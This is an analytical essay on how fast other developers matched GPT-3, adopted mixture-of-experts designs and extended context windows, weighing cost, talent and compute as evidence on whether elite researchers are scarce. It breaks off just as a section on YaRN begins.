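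Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI described GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). They trained eight versions of different sizes, and some abilities appeared only in the largest. Given a few worked examples, that version solved about 80% of three-digit additions, while the next largest, with 13 billion parameters, solved fewer than 10%. According to the essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, many people had expected the gains from size to shrink or vanish at this scale, and the essay's writer was among those surprised when they didn't.

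OpenAI also published its reasons for expecting the bet to pay off. In January 2020 its researchers had reported scaling laws, formulas that predict how a model's error falls as developers add parameters, data and compute. The version in the GPT-3 paper is

L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048),

where L is the average error in predicting the next token and C is the training compute. Ten times as much compute multiplies the error by 10^(−0.048), or about 0.9, so each tenfold increase cuts the error by about a tenth. A rival who trusted this curve would know roughly what it was buying before it spent the money.

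The paper also gave most of the design and training details, including the number and size of the layers, the training settings and the mix of text sources. Readers could calculate the compute needed for training. It takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens require about 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. OpenAI did not release the trained weights, the training code, the dataset or the software that spread the work over many chips. Outsiders could use GPT-3 through an online service, but anyone who wanted their own model had to train it.

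### How long the others took

DeepMind was the first to produce a better model than GPT-3. It finished training the 280-billion-parameter Gopher in December 2020, seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3, and kept it private for a year. Gopher beat the previous best results on 81% of the tasks that DeepMind tested.

The seven-month figure compares a publication date for GPT-3 with an internal date for Gopher. Cottier's guess, in which he has little confidence, is that OpenAI had finished training GPT-3 about seven months before it published. Using that guess and his estimates for the later models gives these lags:

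| Model | Publication to publication | GPT-3's publication to the end of the follower's training | End of training to end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher (DeepMind) | 18 months | 7 months | about 14 months |
| PaLM (Google) | 22 months | about 18 months | about 25 months |
| OPT-175B (Meta) | 23 months | about 19 months | about 26 months |

Gopher and PaLM were attempts to outperform GPT-3, but Meta built OPT-175B to copy it and offered the weights to researchers who applied. Cottier counted a copy as successful if a developer trained the same design from scratch and came within 2% of the original on the same benchmarks. OPT-175B was about 2% worse on average across 14 benchmarks, so it only just qualified. He later wrote in a comment on the study that if he were starting again, he probably would not class OPT-175B as a successful replication.

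The only other explicit attempt to replicate GPT-3 that Cottier knew of came from EleutherAI, a volunteer research collective. Its GPT-NeoX-20B, which finished training in January 2022, had 20 billion parameters, used less than a third of GPT-3's compute, and was clearly worse. CoreWeave, a cloud company that wanted to try out its hardware, supplied the chips for free, and two people did most of the work. Sid Black, the main contributor, thought there was a 40–50% chance that the team had the skill to match GPT-3 and lacked only the compute. Cottier thought this was overconfident because the team had never faced the problems of training at full scale, but he still put the chance above 20%.

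If one accepts his revised view, neither deliberate attempt to copy GPT-3 had fully succeeded two and a half years after its publication. Other developers were still able to build models like it. *The replication and emulation of GPT-3* (Cottier, 2022) found 13 models of the same general type, counting GPT-3, that took at least 10^23 FLOP to train. Their developers included Naver in South Korea, Baidu and Inspur in China, and AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up that had raised about $34.5 million and probably finished its model about a year after GPT-3's publication.

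This is fairly good evidence against pool scarcity, at least for the ability to match a published model. About ten organisations managed it in a little over two years, and several of them would not have been considered frontier laboratories. The main weakness is that the survey selects models by compute and general design, so it can include models that are worse than GPT-3. It also leaves out models that companies kept private, including any that the former OpenAI staff at Anthropic had built by then.

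Cottier was 85% confident, however, that every publicly known model of this kind was built by a company with more than $10 million and a serious interest in machine learning, either alone or with academics or a government. He found none that academics, volunteers or very small companies had built on their own.

### What a copy cost

Cottier spent about 500 hours on the project. He used public sources to make detailed case studies of nine models and consulted about 30 experts, of whom about 17 had worked on large language models. Developers rarely published their costs, so he estimated each one as a range that he was 90% confident contained the true value. He warns that many of these ranges span a factor of ten and that many of his conclusions rest on argument and intuition.

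His estimates for GPT-3 and OPT-175B are:

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million (5–33) | $1.7 million (1.5–2.3) |
| All compute, including experiments and failed runs | $49 million (15–130) | $6 million (4–10) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

The drop in the table from $49 million to $6 million isn't evidence that copying spared Meta some of OpenAI's false starts, because Cottier didn't count the experiments that either company ran. He assumed for both models that total compute cost about three times as much as the final run, with a range of two to five.

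Most of the saving on the final run came from better hardware. OpenAI used Nvidia's V100 chips, while Meta used the newer A100, which had about 2.5 times the peak speed at a similar rental price. Meta also reported getting 47% of its chips' peak speed, compared with 21% for GPT-3. If those reports are right, the two improvements together gave Meta about 5.6 times as much computation per dollar, which accounts for most of the sevenfold difference. A company could have bought the same chips in 2022 without knowing anything about GPT-3.

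The smaller team is a bit more informative, since 11 people did roughly what had taken 25. The work was still hard. Susan Zhang and colleagues, who built OPT-175B, reported that hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts over about two months. Training also became unstable several times, and they had to go back to an earlier checkpoint and change the settings. Fixing these problems took people who could tell what had gone wrong, though it didn't require new ideas.

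Cottier concluded that compute was the main obstacle to replication, followed by expertise in machine learning and engineering. Data and algorithms were much smaller obstacles. He estimated that in a typical project, compute cost 16 times as much as salaries (3–81) and 31 times as much as collecting the raw text (7–97).

The ratio of compute to salaries is weak evidence about scarcity, though. Salaries were a small part of the cost, but a cheap input can still hold up a project if few people can supply it. Cottier acknowledges that his figure leaves out the cost of finding and attracting people with the right experience. Projects that ran short of either compute or skilled people provide better evidence. EleutherAI had capable people but not enough chips. It also lacked ready-made training code, which he thinks delayed it by about two months, compared with two weeks for Meta. Meta probably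 had engineers who could write their own code more quickly.

### Trading compute for talent

Cottier also estimated how far a bigger budget can make up for a weaker team. In his model, the compute cost of a project is

cost = P × K × D / U.

P is what the final run would cost if the developer rented chips at the full rate and ran them at peak speed. K is the compute used by the whole project divided by the compute used by the final run. D is the fraction of the full rental price that the developer pays, and U is the fraction of the chips' peak speed that it achieves. For GPT-3 on A100 chips, P is about $0.8 million.

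A top laboratory might use only as much compute on experiments as on the final run (K = 2), own its chips (D = 0.3) and get half their peak speed (U = 0.5). Its project would cost about $1 million. A less experienced team might use five times the final run's compute in total (K = 5), rent chips at a modest discount (D = 0.63) and get 30% of their peak speed (U = 0.3). Its project would cost about $8.6 million.

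Cottier estimated that a developer with about $2 million for compute (uncertainty range $0.5–5 million) would need skills and hardware that only the top three to seven laboratories had. With about $10 million ($3–30 million), it would need only four people with a combined two years' experience of training models with at least a billion parameters. About five times the money could therefore make up for most of the difference between one of the best teams in the world and a fairly ordinary one. This is evidence against the view that only a few hundred people could have built GPT-3 once its design was public.

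The model probably overstates the value of talent. About a third of the saving, on a logarithmic scale, comes from owning the chips, which cuts the cost by a factor of 2.1. Cottier credits this to talent because the best teams tend to work for companies with their own data centres, but it is neither skill nor experience. Better use of the chips and fewer wasted runs account for the remaining factor of about 4.2. On the other hand, every team in the model already knows what to build, so the model leaves out the cost of choosing the wrong design or never thinking of the right one.

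### What DeepMind and Google were missing

OpenAI built GPT-3 first, although Google had more compute and its researchers had invented the Transformer, the network design GPT-3 uses. DeepMind was also well funded. If ideas were abundant and compute scarce, Google should have built GPT-3 first.

Cottier found that both had the engineers, the data and the chips. He thinks that before May 2020 they didn't appreciate how useful such a model would be or how predictably the benefits grew with size. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, told him that laboratories like Google clearly had the resources even before OpenAI did, but she wasn't sure that building such a model would have been a priority. After GPT-3 they moved fast. Google's PaLM had 540 billion parameters, about three times as many as GPT-3.

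The evidence is weaker for DeepMind than for Google. Geoffrey Irving, who had moved there from OpenAI in October 2019, told Cottier that DeepMind began scaling up language models soon after he arrived. The project therefore started before GPT-3 was public, with a former OpenAI researcher among its leaders, though Irving said that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push".

How long would the rest of the field have taken without OpenAI's papers? Cottier's answer is about six more months, with a range of 1 to 18. He began by asking when people who followed the field would have expected a model like GPT-3, and combined three estimates:

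- Trends in training compute pointed to June 2022, 25 months after the actual publication. He gave this a weight of 30%.
- The largest models often ran well ahead of the trend, and allowing for this brought the gap down to two months. He gave this a weight of 50%.
- One researcher thought GPT-3 had pushed other laboratories in this direction about a year early. He gave this a weight of 20%.

The weighted average is 0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12, or about 11 months. Cottier then cut this to six months, partly because Turc found GPT-3 impressive as engineering but not surprising, and partly because interest in large language models had been growing since 2018.

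This is an informed but shaky guess. The trend lines behind his first estimate gave gaps of 9 to 75 months, depending on which models he included. The starting date is also unclear. If the six months run from GPT-3's publication, a rival without OpenAI's help would have succeeded in November 2020, a month before DeepMind finished Gopher with that help. The estimate makes more sense as six months added to Gopher's actual completion date, which would have moved it to about June 2021.

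Both findings count against the strongest version of the claim that ideas are abundant. Nobody announced a similar model for a year after GPT-3 came out, although Cottier estimates that such projects took only about three months from start to trained model. If everyone had already known what to do, somebody should have had one nearly ready at GPT-3's release. Cottier concludes that independent discovery played no significant part in the spread of these models.

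But if his central estimate is right, OpenAI's entire team brought this advance forward by only six months, and any one member presumably contributed less. Anyone arguing that individual researchers are indispensable would need an estimate closer to the top of his range, or a series of advances in which each delay held up the next.

### Copying and originating

Altman made the general objection to the argument from replication in a December 2024 post on X. He wrote that it is relatively easy to copy something you know works, and extremely hard to do something new and risky when you don't know whether it will work, and that individual researchers rightly get a lot of glory for the latter. Many readers took this as a dig at the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which had just released a strong model that was cheap to train. Altman had an obvious interest in making the point, since others were copying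 OpenAI. OpenAI had also benefited from starting with something known to work when it built GPT-3 on Google's Transformer.

To put rough numbers on the objection, suppose each of the ten research directions in the earlier example costs $50 million to try, and only one works. A laboratory that tries them one at a time needs 5.5 attempts on average, so it should expect to spend $275 million. A laboratory that copies the result, knowing which direction worked, spends $50 million.

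The difference is greater if the first laboratory can't be sure that any of the ten will work. If there is a 50% chance that they all fail, a laboratory prepared to try all ten should expect to spend $387.5 million (half of $275 million plus half of $500 million). Since it has only an even chance of succeeding, the project is worth starting only if success would bring in more than $775 million, while the copyist can go ahead if the result is worth more than $50 million.

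Suppose, in the simpler version, that one researcher can tell in advance that eight of the ten directions are hopeless. The expected cost falls from $275 million to $75 million, so their judgement is worth $200 million to the laboratory. Once the result is public, that judgement saves a rival copying it nothing, because everyone knows which direction works. Even if rivals could match every breakthrough within months, such researchers would still be worth enormous sums to any laboratory that wanted to be first.

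This is a good reply to anyone who infers from fast copying alone that the originators were replaceable, but it doesn't show that they were irreplaceable. Perhaps hundreds of people could have ruled out the same eight directions. The example also makes the search for GPT-3 look more expensive than it probably was, because OpenAI didn't need a full-sized model to test the idea. The smallest of GPT-3's eight versions took less than a thousandth of the compute of the largest, and the scaling laws also came from small models. The remaining risk was that the scaling curve would stop holding at a size nobody had tried.

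The "four minute mile" effect that Epoch AI describes is named after a popular story. In the story, everyone thought it was impossible to run a mile in under four minutes until Roger Bannister did it in 1954, and then others quickly followed. *The 4 minute mile effect*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, concludes from it that seeing someone break a supposed limit enables others to break it.

According to a commenter on the essay, two runners brought the mile record down to 4:01.4 between 1942 and 1945, and it stayed there for so long because the Second World War had disrupted athletics. Bannister knew that his Australian rival John Landy was close to breaking four minutes, and Landy did so six weeks after Bannister did. Landy can't have gone from thinking it impossible to doing it in six weeks. He was nearly there already, much as DeepMind was already scaling up its language models when GPT-3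 appeared.

*Model capabilities and four minute mile*, a short blog post, uses the comparison with the four-minute mile to explain why the best models tend to be so close in capability. It cites intense competition, a similar pool of ideas, and similar access to money and compute. These factors would keep laboratories close even if none learned from another's success. They fit the real history of the mile better than the legend, and they support the view that ideas are abundant rather than the view that originators are special.

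### Whether conviction is a rare insight

Cottier's finding about Google could mean that OpenAI's researchers saw something that Google's did not, or that people at Google saw it too but couldn't get the chips.

David Luan led engineering at OpenAI and then ran Google's language-model effort. In *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, a 2024 Latent Space podcast interview, he recalls waking up stressed every day while OpenAI was scaling up GPT-3, because he assumed Google would do it first. Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the Transformer, was at Google and had already given a talk about wanting a trillion-parameter model.

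When Luan moved to Google, he found out why it hadn't happened. Researchers there bid for chips with credits, so anyone who wanted to run a giant job had to persuade 19 or 20 colleagues to give up their own work. Luan thinks Google would have "destroyed" OpenAI if it had given Shazeer half of its AI chips. In his view, OpenAI won because it concentrated its resources on a few big bets.

Incentives may also have mattered. Luan says part of his job at OpenAI was to explain why it was more than a smaller version of Google's AI laboratory, and that OpenAI's answer was to pursue a few large, visible results. Google's researchers had less need to stand out and could do well by publishing papers in small groups.

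Luan is explaining his own team's victory, so his account may reflect some hindsight. But he had little reason to flatter Google, and his account fits Turc's remark about priorities. It suggests that the idea behind GPT-3 was less rare than Cottier's finding implies, and that Google lacked a research manager with the authority and nerve to take chips away from everyone else. Such managers may also be scarce, but hiring more star researchers wouldn't fix that shortage.

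His story is weaker evidence against pool scarcity. Shazeer, who had the idea at Google, would be on anybody's list of the top few hundred researchers. Luan also says that OpenAI became firmly convinced only after it started seeing results, so even there, having the idea was different from being sure of it. Once GPT-3 was public, Google had those results as well. Its decision to train PaLM therefore doesn't show whether it had previously lacked the insight or a good enough reason to override the credit system.

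## Mixture-of-experts models

Laboratories matched GPT-3 within two years, but the mixture-of-experts design spread much more slowly at first. Researchers at Google showed in January 2017 that it worked for language, but for almost seven years few developers outside Google built large models with it. Then at least five developers released such models between December 2023 and May 2024, and most of the largest open-weight models now use the design.

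### How the design works

A Transformer is a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which lets tokens influence one another, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately and holds most of the parameters. In an ordinary, or dense, model, every token uses all of them. A mixture-of-experts model has many feed-forward networks in a layer, called experts, and each token uses only a few. For each token, the layer works as follows:

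1. A small component called the router calculates a score for every expert.
2. It keeps the k highest scores and discards the rest.
3. It converts the remaining scores into shares that add up to 1.
4. The chosen experts process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs in proportion to the shares.

Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024), in *Mixtral of Experts*, write this as

y = Σ G(x)_i E_i(x), where G(x) = Softmax(TopK(x · W_g)).

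Here x is the list of numbers that represents the token, W_g holds the router's weights, and E_i(x) is the output of expert i. TopK sets every score outside the top k to minus infinity. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so the discarded experts get a share of zero. If four experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1 and k is 2, the first gets e²/(e² + e¹), or 73%, the second gets 27%, and the other two are not run.

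The word "expert" is a bit misleading. When Jiang and colleagues checked which experts their own model used, the pattern was almost the same for philosophy papers as for biology abstracts. The router's choices seemed to depend more on syntax. For instance, it sent the indentation in code to the same experts each time. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (Mercer, Spillard and Martin, 2025) instead describes the experts as specialised models, such as one for maths and one for coding.

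A current Korean model shows how much the design saves. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) lists 61 layers, with 256 experts for the router to choose from, of which each token uses eight. Every token also uses one further expert, called a shared expert. If each expert consists of three tables of 7,168 by 2,048 weights, as is usual, it has about 44 million parameters. The published totals fit if 60 of the 61 layers have experts:

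| | Stored | Used for each token |
|---|---|---|
| Experts in a layer | 257 | 9 |
| Parameters in a layer's experts | 11.3 billion | 0.4 billion |
| Parameters in the experts of 60 layers | 679 billion | 24 billion |
| Everything else | 9 billion | 9 billion |
| Whole model | 688 billion | 33 billion |

A.X K2 has almost four times as many parameters as GPT-3 but needs less than a fifth of the compute per token. Its router chooses from 256 experts, up from 192 in its predecessor. The 64 new experts added about 169 billion parameters, but the model still uses 33 billion for each token.

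### Why such models are hard to train

Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017) found in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* that a router tends to keep choosing the same few experts. Frequently chosen experts get more training and improve, so the router chooses them even more. The other experts learn little and waste the memory they occupy.

The usual remedy is to add a penalty for uneven use to the error that training tries to reduce. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, used

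penalty = α × N × Σ f_i P_i,

where N is the number of experts, f_i is the fraction of tokens that go to expert i, P_i is the average probability that the router gives it, and α is a small constant, 0.01 in their case. With four experts and perfectly even use, N × Σ f_i P_i equals 4 × 4 × (¼ × ¼), or 1. If one expert gets 70% of both and the others get 10% each, it rises to 2.08.

Routing can also make training unstable. A rounding error in a score may send a token to a different expert, which changes the output abruptly. When Fedus and colleagues used a fast, low-precision number format throughout, training failed, but it worked once they calculated the routing at higher precision. Even then, their 395-billion-parameter model was sometimes unstable, while their 1.6-trillion-parameter model, which did far less arithmetic per token, was stable.

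Communication is another difficulty, because the experts don't all fit on one chip. A token's data has to travel to the chips that hold its experts and back, in layer after layer. Shazeer and colleagues point out that a cluster's chips can do arithmetic thousands of times faster than they can exchange data, so they easily end up waiting for the network. Each expert also processes only a fraction of the tokens (one in 32 on average in A.X K2), so a batch must be very large to give every expert enough work to run efficiently.

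### Seven years as mostly a Google project

The basic idea dates from 1991, when Robert Jacobs and colleagues, including Hinton, trained several networks together with a gate that weighted their outputs. All the networks processed every input, so adding networks increased the compute needed.

Shazeer and colleagues made the gate choose a few experts and skip the others. Their largest model had 137 billion parameters, while the best published language model on one standard test at the time had 151 million in its main layers. Another of their models beat that published model after the same number of passes through the data, using 6% of the computation.

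Few people followed this up. *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* (Fedus, Dean and Zoph, 2022) says subsequent research was "relatively dormant" because attention shifted to the Transformer, which Google published later in 2017.

Work picked up in June 2020, a month after GPT-3 appeared. Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *GShard*, put experts into a Transformer and trained a 600-billion-parameter translation model in four days on 2,048 of Google's chips. It translated better than their best dense model, which had taken more than ten times as much chip time. In January 2021, Switch Transformers sent each token to only one expert, which Shazeer and colleagues had thought wouldn't work, and learned up to seven times faster than a dense model with the same compute. By the end of that year Google also had GLaM, which, according to the 2022 review, outperformed GPT-3 with 49%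 fewer operations per token.

Others could already build such models. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced one with 1.75 trillion parameters in June 2021, and Meta's researchers described one with 1.1 trillion that December. But Meta then went back to dense models for OPT-175B and the first three generations of Llama.

### GPT-4 and the rush that followed

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without disclosing its design. In June, the programmer George Hotz claimed on the Latent Space podcast that it was a mixture of eight models with 220 billion parameters each. In July, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis reported that it had about 1.8 trillion parameters and 16 experts, two of which processed each token. The parameter totals are close, but the numbers of experts differ, and OpenAI has confirmed neither account.

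The French start-up Mistral released Mixtral in December 2023. It used 13 billion parameters per token, and by Jiang and colleagues' tests it matched or beat Meta's dense Llama 2 70B on most benchmarks. Anyone could download it. Other open-weight models soon followed:

| Model | Developer | Public release | Total parameters | Used for each token | Routed experts, and number chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
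| Mixtral 8x7B | Mistral | December 2023 | 47 billion | 13 billion | 8, 2 |
| Grok-1 | xAI | March 2024 | 314 billion | about a quarter | 8, 2 |
| DBRX | Databricks | March 2024 | 132 billion | 36 billion | 16, 4 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | DeepSeek | May 2024 | 236 billion | 21 billion | 160, 6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 256, 8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | April 2025 | 400 billion | 17 billion | 128, 1 |
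| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | July 2025 | 1.04 trillion | 33 billion | 384, 8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | August 2025 | 117 billion | 5 billion | 128, 4 |

Google said in February 2024 that Gemini 1.5 Pro, which it kept closed, was also a mixture of experts.

At least three developers were working on mixture-of-experts models at the same time, without having seen one another's results. Mixtral was released first, in December 2023, but xAI has said that it finished pretraining Grok-1 that October. DeepSeek published its own design in January 2024, with experiments on models of up to 145 billion parameters that it can hardly have started and finished within a month. These weren't independent discoveries, though, since all three developers could read Google's papers.

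Meta switched to mixture-of-experts models later than the others, in April 2025. Llama 3.1, which it released in July 2024, included a dense model with 405 billion parameters. Meta's researchers wrote at the time that they had chosen a dense design over a mixture of experts to make training as stable as possible.

The newest open-weight models have continued in this direction. *OpenAI Launches Its First 'Open' AI Models Since 2019* (Jackson, 2025) describes the design of gpt-oss, which was the first official confirmation that OpenAI builds mixture-of-experts models. Kimi K3, the successor to K2, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Moonshot AI releases world's largest open-weight model by parameter count* (Mo and Wu, 2026). Meta's open version of Muse Spark, from October 2026, has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion for each token, according to NDTV's *Meta Releases Open-Weight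 Muse Spark Model For Coding, Agentic Tasks*. Mixtral and DBRX used more than a quarter of their parameters for each token, but Muse Spark and A.X K2 use about 5%.

### Why it took so long and then went so fast

Fedus and colleagues asked in the Switch paper why sparse models weren't widely used. They blamed complexity, training difficulties and communication overhead, as well as the success of dense models, which gave people little reason to try anything else. Difficulty is a good explanation for the years before 2021, and Meta's choice of a dense Llama 3 suggests that it still mattered in 2024. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Google, Meta and the Beijing Academy had all trained sparse models with more than a trillion parameters by the end of 2021, and other labs didn't rush to adopt them.

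Published code helped, but a lack of it doesn't explain the last two years of delay. Google released the code for Switch Transformers, which was designed with Google's own chips in mind, while most other laboratories used Nvidia's. Usable code for Nvidia chips had existed since 2021, and in late 2022 researchers from Stanford, Microsoft and Google released MegaBlocks, which made experts run efficiently on those chips. Databricks used MegaBlocks to train DBRX, and Mistral contributed code based on it to a popular open-source program for running models.

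Discouraging research may have played a part. In 2022 a DeepMind team fitted scaling laws to mixture-of-experts models and found that their advantage over dense models shrank as the models grew. According to the 2022 review, extrapolating the trend implied no benefit beyond about 900 billion parameters, but the team had trained every model on only 130 billion tokens. The extrapolation evidently didn't deter two of the lead researchers, Arthur Mensch and Diego de las Casas, who later worked on Mixtral at Mistral, which Mensch had co-founded after leaving DeepMind.

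The biggest change was in the economics of running models. The compute for each token depends on how many parameters that token uses, but the memory depends on how many the model has in total. At two bytes per parameter, A.X K2 takes up 1,376 gigabytes, so it needs 18 chips with 80 gigabytes each. A dense model with 33 billion parameters would fit on one. For a laboratory that runs its model only occasionally, the extra 17 chips are mostly a waste. With enough users to keep all 18 busy, each token takes about as much arithmetic as it would with the small dense model, and the answers should be much better.

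Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, hardly any company served a large language model to millions of people. Google was an exception because it already ran translation on a huge scale, which may partly explain why its researchers worked on mixture-of-experts models so early. Meta gave its models away, often to people with one or two chips, so it had more reason to stay with dense models. This explanation fits most of the timeline, but it is based on the order of events, not on anything the companies have said about their decisions.

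The reports about GPT-4 also fit the timeline. The routing formula had been public since 2017, so nobody needed the reports to learn the method, but they suggested that the leading laboratory had relied on it for its best model. Mixtral and Grok-1 both have eight experts, the number Hotz gave, but this is weak evidence of imitation because a standard Nvidia server holds eight chips, which makes eight a convenient number anyway. Mistral also had people who knew the design well from DeepMind and did not need a rumour to think of it. ChatGPT's launch and the reports came only seven months apart, so we can't tell from the dates alone which mattered more. Demand seems more likely to be the main cause, because a company with many users would have saved money with this design whatever OpenAI was doing.

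### What DeepSeek changed

DeepSeek adopted the design and modified it. In *DeepSeekMoE*, Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024) argued that when a model has only a few large experts, each one has to learn many unrelated things. They split every expert into several smaller ones and had the router choose proportionally more of them, which left the compute unchanged. Splitting each of 16 experts into four, and choosing eight instead of two, raises the number of possible combinations from 120 to about 4.4 billion.

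They also added shared experts, which process every token, so that the others don't all have to learn the same common knowledge. They credit an early version of this to Microsoft researchers, who had wanted it for engineering reasons. In their tests, a 2-billion-parameter model did about as well as a GShard-style one with 1.5 times the expert parameters and computation. A 16-billion-parameter version performed like Llama 2 7B with about 40% of the computation.

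DeepSeek later replaced the main balancing penalty. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains that the penalty can make the model worse by pushing the router away from the experts that suit a token best. DeepSeek-V3 instead gives every expert an adjustable bonus that affects which experts the router picks but not how the layer weights their outputs. After each training step, the bonus goes down slightly for overused experts and up for underused ones. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) also describes a schedule that lets chips exchange data while they calculate.

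Mercer and colleagues conclude that V3's architecture was not an "out-of-the-blue breakthrough", because GShard, Mixtral and DeepSeek's own earlier paper preceded it. This is fair, but those steps together produced a model that was very cheap to train. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) puts V3's training at 2.788 million chip-hours, or about $5.5 million, excluding earlier experiments.

Other developers adopted some of these changes more readily than the rest. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (Li, 2026) shows that smaller experts became normal, with 128 in Alibaba's Qwen3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss and 384 in Kimi K2. Llama 4 and Kimi K2 have shared experts, but Qwen3 dropped them and balanced the load over much larger batches instead. A.X K2 matches DeepSeek-V3 in width, number of layers, and number and size of experts, so its developers could have taken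 most of the layout from a published report.

DeepSeek also uses methods from other labs. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the model's first few layers, which were dense in V3, now have experts, and a fixed rule, rather than a learned router, assigns tokens to those experts. Researchers at Meta published that kind of routing in 2021.

### Ideas, skill and compute

Most rivals did not want a mixture-of-experts model badly enough to build one sooner, so we can infer little from the seven-year lag about how hard the original researchers were to replace. The lag would be better evidence that particular researchers were indispensable if rivals had wanted such models and had the compute to train them.

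There is better evidence for the importance of one person, Noam Shazeer. He co-wrote the 2017 paper and both GShard and Switch Transformers, so nearly every major step for four years involved him. But between 2013 and 2015 several groups were already trying to switch parts of a network on and off for each input, and one had suggested using only some of the experts. Someone else would probably have made this work, though perhaps not by 2017. Google, his employer, also had unusually good hardware for the work, so it is hard to separate his contribution from the company's.

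DeepSeek is stronger evidence against pool scarcity than most of the companies that matched GPT-3. Few people would have listed its researchers among the top thousand in 2023, yet they improved a method that Google had been developing for years. A defender of the claim could answer that they had belonged on those lists all along, unnoticed. That may be true, but if members of the pool can be identified only after they succeed, the pool could be much larger than anyone thinks.

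A small company can now train a large model of this kind. The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital* describes how Arcee, an American start-up, trained one with 400 billion parameters in 33 days for about $20 million. Arcee had far more published work to draw on than Mistral did in 2023, but some of the model's experts still stopped getting tokens in early runs. Its first balancing method made corrections of the same size whether an expert was slightly or massively overloaded, so the loads kept swinging. Arcee's engineers made the corrections proportional to the imbalance and smoothed them over time. The full run was stable, but because they were short of time and introduced five other fixes at once, they can't be sure how much each one helped.

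## Long context windows

A language model's context window is the number of tokens it can process at once, including the answer it is writing. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 with windows of about 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, and eleven months later Google was testing a model with a window of a million. People outside the big laboratories developed several of the public methods for lengthening windows, so long context is a better test of pool scarcity than GPT-3 or mixture-of-experts models.

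### Why long windows are hard

Part of the difficulty is the arithmetic of attention. For every token, the model calculates a query, a key and a value, each a list of d numbers. It compares each token's query with the other tokens' keys and takes most from the values of those that match best:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V.

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens. Attention compares every query with every key, so a text of n tokens needs about n² comparisons. A text of 128,000 tokens is 32 times as long as one of 4,000 but needs 1,024 times as many comparisons.

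Memory use grows too, though only in proportion to length. While the model generates text, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recalculate them. A typical model with 70 billion parameters has 80 layers, each of which stores eight keys and eight values per token. Each key or value contains 128 numbers, at two bytes per number. This takes about 328 kilobytes per token, or 328 gigabytes for a million tokens, which would fill more than four 80-gigabyte chips for a single user.

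Attention also has no built-in sense of word order, so developers have to add it. Most open-weight models use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which Jianlin Su and colleagues published in 2021. It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as the hand of a clock, and turns the hand further for each later position in the text. For a token at position m, the hand of pair j turns through an angle of

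m × θ_j, where θ_j = 10000^(−2j/d).

When the model compares two tokens, only the difference between their angles matters, so the position part of the score depends on how far apart the tokens are. In Meta's first LLaMA models, d was 128. The fastest hand turned 57 degrees per token, and the slowest needed about 54,000 tokens for a full circle. Meta trained them on texts of 2,048 tokens, so the slowest hand turned only 14 degrees during a text. In a text of 8,192 tokens it would turn 54 degrees, well outside the range covered in training.

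*Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation* (Chen, Wong and colleagues, 2023) reports that LLaMA's perplexity rose from about 7 to over 1,000 on texts longer than those it was trained on, which is about as bad as an untrained model. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among. Fine-tuning on longer texts for more than 10,000 batches extended the effective window only from 2,048 tokens to 2,560.

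### Position interpolation and its two discoverers

The solution that Chen and his colleagues at Meta found was to squeeze the new positions into the old range. If the original window is L tokens and the new one is L′, the token at position m gets the angles for position

m × L / L′.

Extending the window from 2,048 tokens to 8,192 means dividing every position by four. Token 6,000 gets the angles of position 1,500, and token 6,001 gets those of position 1,500.25. LLaMA never trained on fractional positions, but their angles lie between angles it did train on. After 1,000 steps of fine-tuning, the smallest LLaMA had a perplexity of 6.77 on books with a window of 32,768 tokens, better than the original model's 7.20 at 2,048 tokens. Its performance on short texts barely declined.

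Just before the Meta team released its paper in June 2023, it learned that an independent developer known as kaiokendev had already published the idea in a blog post about SuperHOT, an adaptation of LLaMA for writing fiction. kaiokendev had used it to extend the model's context window from 2,000 tokens to 8,000. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the post as concurrent work, and EleutherAI credits both the team and kaiokendev in its explanation of the method.

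The two discoveries were almost certainly independent. Kaiokendev's post came out before Meta's paper, and Meta's team could hardly have done its experiments between hearing of the post and releasing the paper. It tested models with up to 65 billion parameters and used 128 A100 chips for most of its training runs. The lag between the two publications was very short, but the internal lag could be longer, because neither side has said when it first got the method working.

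This is direct evidence against pool scarcity. Kaiokendev didn't work for a lab and wouldn't have been on anyone's list of the top thousand researchers, but found the same thing as a team at one of the world's richest companies.

A defender of pool scarcity could fairly reply that the discovery was small. It takes a line or two of code, and anyone with LLaMA's weights could test it with little compute. Chen and colleagues note that people on Reddit had already got it working with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights. Meta's paper also went beyond the blog post by showing that the method worked on much larger models and explaining why. So the case suggests that many people can find improvements when experiments need little compute, but we can't tell from it how many could do so when each experiment takes a thousand chips.

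### NTK-aware scaling and YaRN

Other people soon improved on position interpolation, mostly in Reddit posts. Two of the posters, bloc97 and emozilla, wrote up the results with two co-authors in *YaRN* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2023).

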